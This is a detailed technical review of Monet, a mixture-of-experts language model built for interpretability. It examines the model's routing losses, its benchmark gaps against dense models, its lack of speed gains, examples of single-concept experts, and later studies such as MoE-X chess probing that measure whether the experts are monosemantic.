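The scores g in this formula have to be averages over many tokens, because most scores are zero on any single token and the logarithm of zero would make the loss infinite. The published formula doesn't show this averaging. The loss is smallest, at ln 512 (about 6.238), only when every half-expert receives the same average score, 1/512.

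The ambiguity loss looks at each token separately:

L_amb = (1 / 2H) Σₕ [ (1 − maxᵢ g¹ₕᵢ) + (1 − maxⱼ g²ₕⱼ) ]

It is zero if each head gives all its weight to one half-expert in each store, and close to one if each head spreads its weight thinly. It is meant to make the model assign each token to a particular expert.

A router can satisfy both losses at once. Suppose a store has two half-experts and a batch has two tokens. If both tokens have the scores (0.5, 0.5), use is perfectly even, but the ambiguity is 0.5. If one token has the scores (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), use is just as even and the ambiguity is zero. Together, the losses push the router towards choosing different experts for different tokens, and only a few for each.

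The full training objective is the prediction loss plus both extra losses, each multiplied by the same weight λ:

L = L_LM + λ L_unif + λ L_amb

Park and colleagues tried four values of λ on the 1.4B model. The last column of the table is the average score on eight benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| λ | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
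| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

They chose λ = 0.001 for all their other models because it had the highest score, but the scores differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. A safer conclusion is that λ makes little difference to performance.

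The middle columns are more informative, and show that Monet hardly needs extra losses to use its half-experts evenly. Without them, the uniformity loss is only 0.195 above its minimum, which means that the typical half-expert (by geometric mean) gets 82% of an equal share. At λ = 0.001 it gets 96%. Splitting the router in two may be the reason. In *OmniMoE*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a model of tiny experts whose router, like Monet's, scores the rows and columns of a grid separately. All its experts were used at least sometimes. When they replaced this router with an ordinary one that scores every expert directly, only 4% of the experts were ever active, despite a carefully tuned balancing loss.

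The ambiguity loss has a larger effect. The average score of a head's highest-scoring half-expert, which equals one minus the ambiguity, rises from 0.39 without the losses to 0.50 at the chosen setting. The best pair in a head then gets roughly 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of that head's weight. The rest goes to other experts, so the model is still far from using one expert per head for each token. At λ = 0.005 the best pair would get more than half, but benchmark performance would drop by 0.8 points.

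The ablation doesn't measure whether the losses make experts clearer, although that is the stated purpose of the ambiguity loss. It also can't separate the effects of the two losses, because λ multiplies both.

Using every half-expert equally also makes it harder for each one to represent a single concept, because some concepts are thousands of times more common in text than others. Common concepts have to be split among several half-experts, while several rare concepts have to share one.

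### One router for four layers

Each group of four consecutive layers shares one router, which sits in the group's first layer. The 24-layer models therefore compute six sets of routing scores, in layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and the 4.1B model, which has 32 layers, computes eight. By the fourth layer of a group, three rounds of attention and feedforward processing have changed the hidden state, but the choice of experts still comes from the first layer.

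This turns out to cost very little in performance. Park and colleagues compared the standard 1.4B model with a version that has a router in every layer, and both with an ordinary model without experts:

| Model | Parameters | Trillions of operations for 2 million tokens | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.345 billion | 6,226 | 0.518 |
| Monet, a router every four layers | 1.465 billion | 6,745 | 0.510 |
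| Monet, a router in every layer | 1.767 billion | 8,018 | 0.511 |

Giving every layer its own router takes 19% more computation and gains 0.1 points, so sharing routers is an easy choice if only benchmark scores matter. The comparison doesn't test whether separate routers would make experts easier to interpret.

Monet scores slightly below the ordinary model. In the two ablations, neither removing the extra losses nor adding routers closed this gap. If the gap isn't chance, it probably comes from the routed layers themselves.

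Neither ablation varies the number of experts. The paper concludes that increasing this number holds "significant promise" for interpretability, yet every Monet model has 262,144 experts per layer. A comparison with, say, 64 half-experts per store instead of 512 would have tested the design's central idea directly.

### Benchmark scores against ordinary models

For a fair comparison, Park and colleagues also trained three ordinary, or dense, models from scratch, using Meta's widely copied LLaMA transformer design. They trained both the dense and Monet models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of high-quality web pages and educational material, in 50,000 steps of 2 million tokens each.

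All the models were then tested on the same eight benchmarks, which mostly use multiple-choice questions to test school knowledge, everyday physics and common sense. The table shows the average fraction of correct answers with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five.

| Dense and Monet sizes | Examples | Dense | Monet VD | Monet HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M and 850M | 0 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
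| 1.3B and 1.4B | 0 | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 3.8B and 4.1B | 0 | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| 770M and 850M | 5 | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| 1.3B and 1.4B | 5 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 3.8B and 4.1B | 5 | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

The dense model has the highest average in every row. VD trails it by 0.6 to 1.0 points without examples and by 0.7 to 1.7 points with them. HD trails by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Monet also has 8 to 10% more parameters than the dense model in each row, and at the middle size it needs 8% more computation to process the same text.

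The dense model outperforms VD consistently, which means more than a one-point difference on a single benchmark would. Across eight benchmarks, three sizes and two kinds of prompt, the dense model wins 38 of 48 comparisons, VD wins 8, and 2 are ties. The dense model wins every comparison on MMLU, which tests school and professional subjects, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text.

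Three model sizes are too few to tell whether Monet falls further behind the ordinary model as it grows. The largest gap is 1.7 points, for the 4.1B model with five examples, but the zero-shot gaps don't widen steadily with size. About a third of the 1.7 points comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where VD did unusually badly, scoring 0.525 against the ordinary model's 0.574. This could be a fluke, since HD, normally the weaker version, scored 0.545 there.

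A gap of about one point is small next to the damage done by replacing a model's own activations with SAE reconstructions, as the experiments with Gemma Scope show, but it is larger relative to what a model gains from added size. Going from 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters raised the dense model's score without examples by only 3.6 points, and VD's deficit at the largest size, 0.9 points, is a quarter of that. Interpolating between the dense models on a logarithmic scale of size suggests that one with about 2.9 billion parameters would match the 4.1B Monet. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that Monet's design lowers scores about as much as shrinking the dense model by a quarter.

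Choosing Monet over an ordinary model involves a performance trade-off, which is fairly modest for VD and larger for HD. In their introduction, Park and colleagues promise knowledge manipulation "without performance trade-offs", but they are referring to pruning an existing Monet model. They summarize the benchmark results by saying that Monet "maintains competitive performance" against dense models with the same total number of parameters. "Competitive" is fair for VD, though the totals aren't quite the same.

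Monet might also compare less well with an ordinary model on other benchmarks. Shi and colleagues trained PEER, the earlier design with a million one-neuron experts, and a dense model that used the same number of parameters per token. On seven benchmarks much like Monet's, PEER did better, scoring 48.9% against 45.9%. But after further training, PEER scored 27.0% and the dense model 32.3% on a set of tests that included mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PEER scored 31.4% and the dense model 46.3%. Monet's experts differ from PEER's, so it may not share this weakness. The eight benchmarks in the table can't show whether it does, because they hardly test multi-step reasoning.

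### No gain in speed

Engineers usually choose a mixture of experts because its capacity can grow without a proportional increase in computation per token (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, *Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026).

With dense routing, a Monet layer needs at least as much compute as the ordinary layer it replaces, plus the compute for routing.

For comparison, Park and colleagues tested OLMoE, a conventional mixture of experts that does a similar amount of work per token. It has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them on each token. After 100 billion tokens of training, it scored 0.502 without examples, against 0.478 for the 1.4B VD model. OLMoE learned from different text, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

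The routers identify which half-experts are idle, but skipping them is difficult. Maresca, who corresponded with Monet's designers, attributes this to load balancing. Graphics processors are fast when they multiply many matrices of the same shape at once, so a conventional mixture of experts gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens. If too few tokens arrive, the software fills the empty places with padding, and if too many arrive, it drops some. With experts that stand for single concepts, an expert for a common concept would overflow while thousands of others processed padding.

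Maresca proposes borrowing a method from MegaBlocks, software for conventional mixtures of experts that doesn't need equal numbers of tokens. It works like this:

1. Run the routers, which gives a large table of tokens and half-experts in which most entries are zero.
2. Reorder the tokens so that those with the same half-experts are next to each other. The nonzero entries then form blocks.
3. Multiply only within those blocks and skip the rest.

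MegaBlocks drops no tokens and allows blocks of different sizes. Maresca cautions, however, that it was made for much larger experts, so part of the benefit might disappear with experts as small as Monet's.

The number of heads also limits how much arithmetic skipping can save. At the code's default setting, each of eight heads keeps about one sixteenth of the half-experts in a store. If their selections were independent, the heads together would need about 40% of the store for every token, so even perfect skipping would save only about 60% of the feedforward arithmetic. Lowering k or ignoring half-experts with negligible scores would save more, but either change could affect what the model can do.

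No published version of Monet seems to use this method. One of the designers told Maresca that they were writing a faster GPU program for a related problem, pruning single experts without writing out all 262,144 pair scores. The news list published with Park and colleagues' code ends in January 2025 and has no entry for such a program.

Shi and colleagues have since shown that very small experts with their own weights can be fast. Their OmniMoE, like PEER, uses one-neuron experts. PEER fetches each token's experts from scattered places in memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for them. OmniMoE groups the requests from a whole batch of tokens by expert and loads each group of experts once for all the tokens that need it. In a test with 4,096 tokens, this cut the processing time from PEER's 73 milliseconds to 6.7.

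A full OmniMoE model with 6.4 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.7 billion per token, scored five points higher on the seven benchmarks than a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters. It generated text almost as fast, at 14,200 tokens per second against 14,800. Monet forgoes roughly this tradeoff of slightly slower generation for higher scores.

But OmniMoE stores its experts separately, so it still has the memory problem that Monet was designed to solve. Each layer also contains an ordinary feedforward network that processes every token, and removing it lowered the reasoning scores by about a fifth. As with PEER, some of the model's knowledge could therefore be stored in ordinary neurons. Shi and colleagues wanted efficiency and didn't test whether their experts stand for single concepts.

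### Released models and their scale

Park and colleagues released nine trained models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Six are the VD and HD models in the benchmark table. The other three are VD models of about the middle size:

- CodeMonet trained on 100 billion tokens of source code in about 86 programming languages.
- The chat model is the 1.4B model after further training on instructions and answers. A single graphics processor was enough for this step, during which the routers' keys stayed fixed.
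- VisionMonet extends the chat model to accept images, which brings it to 1.6 billion parameters.

Two of the models, the 1.4B text model and CodeMonet, have an online viewer for exploring their experts. Park and colleagues also provide code for running Monet with vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly.

No larger Monet model has followed, and no other group appears to have published a replication of the benchmark results. The closest work is the smaller project in *Interpretable by Construction*, which changes the design. Its author doesn't expect to be confident that the approach scales until seeing it work in a model with at least 8 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest Monet.

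All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in the same month as Monet, has 671 billion parameters, about 160 times as many as the largest Monet, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 148 times as much text. The big developers have also kept to far fewer experts than Monet. Shi and colleagues report 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2, another large Chinese model.

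The 4.1B VD model answers 38% of MMLU questions correctly without examples. Guessing would get 25%, and leading models have scored around 90% for years. Monet's experts therefore divide up a fairly small amount of knowledge. A model with far more knowledge would have to fit many more concepts into its experts, and nobody has tested whether 262,144 experts per layer would still be enough to keep those concepts separate.

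## Reading single experts: the examples for and against one concept each

To find out what an expert responds to, Park and colleagues ran web text from C4 through the language models and source code through CodeMonet. They sorted the tokens by the expert's routing score and printed the top ten or twenty with a few words of context. Readers can then look for what the tokens have in common.

The scores appear as percentages, and one expert reaches 104%. A single head's scores add up to 100%, so this figure must be a sum over several heads. The 1.4B model has eight heads, so the scores in a layer add up to 800% for each token. An expert with a score of 80% therefore gets only a tenth of the layer's routing weight.

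### States, compounds and two kinds of "Bay"

The heading "U.S. States" fits expert 73,329 in group 2. Its top ten tokens all come from state names, with scores between 76% and 81%. They include the ends of "Dakota" and "Iowa", the abbreviation "Va.", the "York" of New York and the "Mexico" of New Mexico. The tokens share no spelling, so the expert can't simply be detecting a word. Only seven of the ten follow the name of a town, as in "Las Vegas, Nevada". Ten examples are too few to tell whether Canadian provinces get somewhat lower scores.

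The heading for expert 147,040 in group 5, "Chemical Compounds", fits slightly less well. The O in HClO has the highest score, 81%, and the list also includes sulphur dioxide and carbon tetrachloride. But two of the ten tokens are the F in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be recipes in a nutrition study. Another is the R in "R3 and R4", placeholders for unspecified parts of a molecule. The heading "Short symbols in scientific text" would cover all ten.

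Park and colleagues use two experts to argue that context matters more than vocabulary. Expert 54,136 responds to the token "Bay" in the statistical terms "Bayesian", "Bayes Theorem" and "naive bayes", while expert 48,936 responds to it in "Bay Area". This supports their argument because a language model processes text from left to right. At "Bay", the router has no access to "esian" and has to rely on the preceding words, such as "order statistics, and". Both experts belong to group 4, so the same routers chose between them.

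The examples for expert 48,936 are less convincing. Its heading is "Bay Areas", but only three of its top ten tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water", in the names of public bodies such as the San Diego County Water Authority. Perhaps the common theme is regional geography, or water.

A similar doubt applies to expert 81,396 in the 4.1B model, which Park and colleagues describe as responding to physicists in electromagnetism. Its list has nine tokens with scores up to 95%, all from the names Maxwell and Einstein. Faraday's name comes directly after Maxwell's in three of the examples, but no piece of "Faraday" is on the list.

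### Experts for code

In CodeMonet, expert 52,338 has the heading "String Data Type". A string is a piece of text that a program handles as data. Five of the expert's nine tokens come from search patterns such as "a-zA-Z", which match any letter, and three come from names containing the word "String". The ninth is an ampersand in code about a clock, with no obvious connection to strings. Park and colleagues conclude that the model consistently maps knowledge about strings in different programming languages to this expert. The examples do appear to come from more than one language, but the highest score is only 36%, and nine examples are too few to show that the mapping is consistent.

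Expert 77,636 is a better example of an expert with one concept, although its heading is just "JavaScript". Its tokens, with scores of 95% to 98%, come from "getAttribute" and "attr", two names for reading a property of a web page element. Some of the snippets look like Java. The expert therefore seems to respond to the operation under either name, and possibly in more than one language.

Other code experts handle narrow points of syntax. Every token listed for expert 14,661 is a closing quotation mark and a full stop, just before one of two Python commands for assembling text. The tokens listed for expert 21,928 are all the closing bracket of a Java type. *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly describes experts in other models as specializing in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rather than in broad subjects like biology.

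### Experts that respond to pictures

VisionMonet, the version that accepts images, provides a different kind of evidence, because a picture of something purple doesn't contain the letters "pur". An image encoder turns each picture into 196 image tokens, which pass through the same layers and routers as text. Park and colleagues trained the model on pictures with instructions and answers but kept the routers' keys fixed from the training on text. They collected the pictures and text tokens with the highest scores for an expert.

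The Monet paper shows twelve such experts and contrasts green with purple, black with sunlight, and aviation with bodies of water. The fifteen scores for the "Purple" text tokens are very consistent, all between 84% and 88%. The "Inscriptions" expert responds to text about words written on objects, such as a motto, a licence plate and a piece of Hebrew embroidery. This concept is quite abstract, and a picture can also show it.

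The "Bridges" expert is less clear and may respond to landmarks in general. Its highest-scoring text token comes from "crater", and five of its fifteen come from mentions of a crater, a crag, a hollow tree or the Matterhorn. The "Black" expert gives the word "blackmail" a score of 83%, though its other examples are mostly about black-and-white photography.

Monet's ability to match pictures with words may come partly from its image encoder, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. An image token for something purple may therefore already resemble the word "purple" when it reaches the first router.

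### Tortoiseshell, tortillas and torture

An appendix to the paper lists two experts for each of four school subjects. The pruning experiments use the same subjects, so Park and colleagues presumably picked experts that were especially active on questions in those subjects. On web text, the results are mixed.

| Heading | Expert | Group | Tokens with the highest scores | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
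| Biology | 234,514 | 2 | plants, trees, animals, bees | 30% |
| Biology | 168,250 | 5 | pieces of tortoiseshell, tortilla, torture and suture; words in sentences about threatened species | 52% |
| Economics | 190,658 | 2 | marks, dollars, millions, billions | 45% |
| Economics | 101,512 | 5 | "Ob" in Obama; "Ins" at the start of a word | 40% |
| Math | 196,851 | 2 | "Statistics", mostly in Bureau of Labor Statistics | 82% |
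| Math | 283 | 4 | pieces of million, centimeter, milligram and graphic | 54% |
| Psychology | 29,260 | 4 | pieces of psychoeducational, apraxia and "et al." | 23% |
| Psychology | 110,156 | 4 | child, marriage, couples, pediatric, qualified | 33% |

The three experts from group 2 each have a recognisable theme, although the "Math" expert is about American statistical agencies, not mathematics. The experts from groups 4 and 5 are harder to interpret.

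Expert 168,250 is polysemantic. Of its 19 tokens, 14 are pieces of similarly spelled words: tortoise, tortoiseshell, tortilla, torture, suture, couture and agriculture. "Tortoise" always refers to a material or colour here, as in spectacle frames, rather than the animal. The other five tokens are words such as "but", "of" and "species" in sentences about extinct or threatened species, so they relate to biology but not to the other 14.

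On a more charitable reading, the "Economics" expert 101,512 might stand for health insurance, although the word "insurance" never appears on its list. Thirteen of its 19 tokens are "Ob", and seven of those come from "Obamacare", the American health insurance law. Five more are "Ins", from "insider" (twice), "insuring", "inspector" and "insulate". Every "Ins" is the first token of a web page, so the model has only those three letters as input, and insurance would be a reasonable guess at the page's topic. This reading doesn't explain the last token, "best" in "bestie".

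For expert 283, twelve of the 19 tokens are "mill", seven times in "million" and five times in units such as "millimeter" and "milligram". Four are "cent" in "centimeters". Those sixteen relate to quantities, so the label "Math" has some basis. The other three are "graph" in "graphic", in text about design. The simplest description is that the expert responds to certain word beginnings, several of which are common in mathematics. A similar pattern appears in CodeMonet, where 18 of the 19 tokens for the "C++" expert 21,294 are "ST" or "St" in names such as STREAM, STARTED and STDIN.

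A token's position in its word may be part of the explanation. The first piece of a word often isn't enough to identify the word, and "tort", "mill" and "Ins" are all first pieces. Many tokens of the clearer experts are last pieces, such as the ends of "Dakota", "Iowa" and "Maxwell", which complete the word. But "Bay" and "pur" are also first pieces, and their experts are consistent. The unclear experts aren't confined to the earliest layers either, since some are in groups 4 and 5, which cover layers 13 to 20 of 24.

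An expert for ambiguous word beginnings might have one well-defined function. It would still be a poor target for pruning, because switching off expert 283 to remove mathematical knowledge could also affect text about graphic design.

A list can also look coherent just because it repeats one token. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found this when they sorted tokens from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model into clusters in three ways. At least 95% of each kind of cluster passed an automatic interpretability check, but samples of ten tokens from a cluster averaged only 1.1 different tokens with one method, compared with 4.3 with another. Monet's top-ten lists contain eight different tokens for US states, two for "Bay Areas" and, ignoring capital letters, one for "Bayesian". By this measure the states expert is the most impressive of the three. The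 "Bay Area" examples show that context matters; without them, the "Bayesian" expert could be mistaken for a word detector.

### Descriptions written by the model

Interpreting experts by hand is slow, so Park and colleagues also had the chat model describe its own experts. They averaged the vectors representing the tokens that activate an expert. Then they asked the model what "the word X" means, with the average vector in place of X. The method adapts earlier work in which language models explained their own hidden states, and it needs no second model.

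The Monet paper shows the model's descriptions of two experts. The tokens of one, expert 232,717, are all "age" at the end of "cartilage", with scores from 87% to 104%. The model's four descriptions of this expert include a thin protective membrane around tissues and organs, a gelatinous substance that supports living cells, and a tough substance that forms "the outer layer of cells in animals, plants, and fungi". All four are about biological tissue, which the letters "age" alone would not suggest. But none mentions joints or bones, and the last sounds more like a cell wall, so someone who saw only the descriptions would be unlikely to guess "cartilage".

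The model's descriptions of expert 51, which has the heading "Expertise", include a person with a valuable skill and a person appointed to a task. Seven of the expert's nine tokens are the "pert" in "Expertise:", a label that introduces short entries about scientists. The entries mention Iraqi nuclear research, biological warfare and death from natural causes. They may all come from one web page listing scientists who died, in which case this expert's list covers very little text.

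The method is also a weak test of whether an expert responds to a single concept, because it averages the tokens before asking for a meaning and so produces one description whether the expert responds to one thing or to five. For expert 168,250, it would average tortillas with threatened species. The expert's own weights affect the description only through the choice of tokens. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate these explanations "only qualitatively" and leave a quantitative evaluation to future work.

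### What the lists leave out

Park and colleagues print token lists for 40 experts from five models, including four experts they link to toxic language. They don't say how they chose these examples or what share of all experts has a clear meaning. The 1.4B text model alone has about 1.57 million experts, with 262,144 in each of six groups.

Outsiders could estimate this share from MonetLLM's public dataset *codemonet-vd-1.4B-100BT-hf-viewer-data*, which contains the example files for CodeMonet's online viewer. Rating 400 experts drawn at random would give the share to within about five percentage points. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

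The lists also show only the highest scores. As an invented example, suppose an expert scores 0.8 on 100 tokens from the names of states and 0.02 on 10,000 tokens about other things. Its top twenty would all be states, but the other tokens would make up 71% of its total routing score (200 of 280). Low scores are common in Monet. In the sample run that Park and colleagues published with their code, the scores of the 102 experts active on "County" add up to at most 8, an average of less than 0.08. Almost every score on the printed lists is higher than that, and most are several times higher.

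A routing score also measures only when the model uses an expert, not what the expert contributes. *Interpretable by Construction* makes the same distinction between what an expert "tends to fire on" and what it computes. The router compares the hidden state with its keys, so a coherent list shows that the hidden state contains information about, say, US states. Ordinary models have such information too, and SAEs can find it. To show that expert 73,329 itself stores knowledge about states, researchers would have to examine how its output changes the model's predictions or switch it off alone, whereas the pruning experiments switch off thousands of experts at a time.

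The four layers in a routing group share scores but not weights, so a single list of top tokens describes four different networks. For example, expert 73,329 has a separate network in each of layers 5 to 8, and each could do something different with the names of states.

A label may describe only one of an expert's two halves. The two "Psychology" experts are in the same group, and their numbers are 512 × 57 + 76 and 512 × 215 + 76. If the paper numbers experts as the code does, both have half-expert 76 as their second half. Two experts picked at random would share a half about once in 256 times, so this may well not be a coincidence. Both experts' lists include text about children and therapy, and that theme could come from half-expert 76 rather than from either pair.

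Another pair suggests the opposite. Experts 283 and 51, both in group 4, have the same first half, number 0, but one responds to "million" and "centimeters" and the other to "Expertise". (Expert 51 comes from the chat model, which has the same router keys as the 1.4B text model.) Two pairs aren't enough to tell how much of an expert's meaning comes from its halves. A better test would compare the top tokens of many experts that share a half with those of experts that don't, which the viewer for the 1.4B model should make possible.

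### Meanings that depend on several experts

Each list describes a single expert, but the model always uses more than one together. In the sample run, "City", "County", "San" and "Francisco" each activate at least 60 experts, while "of" and "and" activate fewer than 20. The words with the most content activate the most experts, and what the model represents may depend on the combination of experts.

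Training on prediction error might encourage this. In a 2026 LessWrong exchange about *Interpretable by Construction*, the commenter who gave the example of "dog", "cat" and, when both experts are active, "bird" argued that it does. A model can keep lowering its error by assigning more features to particular combinations of experts, so superposition moves into the combinations instead of disappearing. The commenter suggested training towards a fixed target, such as the outputs of a larger model. Monet is trained on prediction error. Its ambiguity loss encourages each head to concentrate on fewer experts, but nothing in its training objective discourages codes that combine experts from different heads.

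The post's author replied by proposing a test that takes pairs of experts that are often active together and compares how often both are active with the rate expected if they were independent. If each expert is active on 10% of tokens, that expected rate is 1%. The author expects truly monosemantic experts to come close to the expected rate, and experts that take part in combined codes to differ from it.

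The test would need changes to work on Monet, because experts that share a half are dependent by design. With the code's default setting, a head selects about one in 16 half-experts from each store. If it selected half-experts independently, a given expert would be active in that head on one token in 256, and two unrelated experts would be active together on one in 65,536. Two experts with the same first half use only three half-experts in total, so they would be active together on one token in 4,096, 16 times as often, even without any hidden code.

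Comparing only experts without a common half would avoid this problem, but related concepts also tend to occur together, so an expert for rivers and an expert for bridges should often be active together even if both are perfectly monosemantic. A more direct test would be to check whether the tokens on which both experts are active combine the two concepts, like a bridge over a river, or mean something new, like the bird.

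Ordinary mixture-of-experts models provide some evidence that combinations of experts can be easier to interpret than single experts. Ye and colleagues studied six such models with 32 to 128 experts per layer. They found single experts polysemantic, but a token's path, meaning the sequence of its highest-scoring experts over several layers, was easier to interpret. In one model, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or statement, or separated hours from minutes. In another, tokens with identical paths through nine layers often had related meanings in different languages. One group included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. Ye and colleagues conclude that the path, not the expert, is the natural unit for interpreting these models.

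This may apply less to Monet. Ye and colleagues explain their result partly by how little a single choice among a few dozen experts can express, whereas a Monet head chooses among 262,144. But a token in the 1.4B model also goes through six rounds of routing with eight heads each, and nobody appears to have published a study of the resulting paths.

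## How later studies measured single-concept experts

The Monet paper gives no score for how often an expert represents a single concept. Other researchers have since developed ways to measure this, mostly on other mixture-of-experts models. Some examine the neurons inside an expert, some whole experts, and one group the path a token takes through several layers of experts. Monet's claim is about whole experts, so results for neurons or paths are only indirect evidence for or against it.

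### Monet on a chessboard

Only one of these studies tested Monet. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and checked how well single neurons matched the position on the board. Unlike ordinary text, chess has a complete list of facts that a neuron could represent. With 12 kinds of piece (six white and six black) and 64 squares, there are 768 facts such as "there is a white knight on f3".

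The researchers gave each model two scores. Coverage takes each fact in turn, finds the neuron that detects it best, and grades that neuron by its F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the neuron's detections that are correct, and R is recall, the share of the actual cases that it detects. Coverage is the average of the 768 best F1 scores. Reconstruction, a stricter measure, uses only neurons that detect some fact with at least 95% precision. It rebuilds whole positions from them and uses F1 to score these against the real board.

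Yang and colleagues wanted to test their own design, MoE-X, which aims to give each neuron, rather than each expert, a single meaning. In their preliminary tests, neurons matched the board better when a layer was wider and fewer of its neurons were active. A mixture of experts has both properties because it is equivalent to one very wide layer that multiplies each expert's neurons by its routing score, so the neurons of unselected experts are all zero.

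MoE-X has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to zero, and its router favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Running all eight experts to count their active neurons would waste computation, so the router estimates the share instead. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the inputs to an expert's neurons from summary statistics of the expert's weights. If the inputs follow a bell curve, the share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, an expert with μ = −1 would have 16% of its neurons active and an expert with μ = 0 would have 50%, so the router would favour the first.

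The table lists the results from highest to lowest reconstruction score. Lower loss means better prediction, and higher coverage and reconstruction mean more interpretable neurons. GEGLU and SoLU are activation functions that other researchers had proposed for interpretability, and Switch is a conventional mixture of experts.

| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
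| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Ordinary model, trained longer | 0.674 | 0.377 | – |
| MoE-X, from scratch | 0.657 | 0.398 | – |
| Ordinary model (GELU) | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary model with ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet HD | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| Monet VD | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| Ordinary model with GEGLU | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.209 |
| Ordinary model with SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

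Both versions of Monet predicted chess moves slightly better than the ordinary model, but their neurons matched the board less well. HD beat VD on all three measures, although VD had done better on the language benchmarks.

MoE-X outscored Monet partly because it started from a trained model. Yang and colleagues built it by upcycling, or copying the weights of a trained ordinary model into the experts and then training further. Without upcycling, its lead over Monet HD in reconstruction shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13. They don't say that Monet also started from trained weights, and its tiny experts would make that harder to arrange. Upcycling doesn't explain why Monet scored below the ordinary model, though. Chance might explain some of that gap, since the table has no margins of error, and replacing GELU with ReLU in the ordinary model lowered coverage by 0.044, the same as the difference between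 the ordinary model and Monet HD.

A bigger problem is that the test scored neurons multiplied by their routing scores, whereas Monet's published examples rank tokens by routing score alone. In HD, 512 experts share each bottom piece and its neurons. Scaling those neurons separately for every expert would test experts, but scaling them once for each bottom piece would test only half-experts. The paper doesn't specify which method it used, or how many experts its Monet models had. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that Monet's design produces cleaner neurons, but weaker evidence about its experts.

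Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet scores low because its paired keys make the experts' routing scores depend on one another. Maresca described the same problem, in which selecting two experts also selects the unwanted experts that combine their halves. PEER's low scores fit this explanation, since its experts have separate weights but its router also uses paired keys. However, both models also have very small experts, which could also explain the scores, and nobody has repeated the test on either model with an ordinary router.

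Monet's design already includes a ReLU, so the lack of one can't be the reason. For MoE-X, most of the improvement over Switch came from switching to ReLU, which raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only 0.011.

### Grading written descriptions

Ordinary language has no list of facts like the 768 for chess, so researchers use language models as judges. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron or feature and writes a short explanation. A test then measures how well that explanation predicts the activations, and the average over many features gives a score for the whole model. In a now common version that takes less compute, called detection, the judge only has to identify which of several texts activate the feature.

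For their language test, Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X on web text and scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. Llama 3.1 70B explained each neuron from 20 activating passages of 32 tokens each, then judged 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Ten of the 100 activating passages came from each tenth of the activation range, so the test covers the weaker activations that are missing from Monet's published lists.

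The smaller MoE-X scored about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and the larger MoE-X scored better. MoE-X also avoids reconstruction error. On one collection of web text, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 22.8 to 31.6 when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions, while the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4. Monet wasn't part of this test.

A fair comparison between these scores and a future score for Monet would need the same explainer, judge and sampling method for both models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores.

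### How many neurons a concept needs

*The Expert Strikes Back*, which found cleaner neurons inside experts than in ordinary models, relied on a method called k-sparse probing. For a concept such as "this token is part of Python code", it works like this:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and record the activations hⱼ of all neurons in a layer or expert.
2. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation on the two kinds of token, |mean(hⱼ with the concept) − mean(hⱼ without it)|.
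3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier that sees only those.
4. Measure the classifier's F1 score on a quarter of the tokens that it didn't see in training.

If the classifier does well using one neuron (k = 1), that neuron tracks the concept, but if it needs 64, the concept is spread over many neurons. The researchers tested 58 concepts in 12 models, with k from 1 to 64. The gap between experts and ordinary layers was largest at k = 1.

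Two features of the method favour mixtures of experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so those tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 candidates, while an ordinary model with 48 layers would have 48. OLMoE, with about 7 billion total parameters, clearly outperformed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. That comparison partly answers the second objection but not the first.

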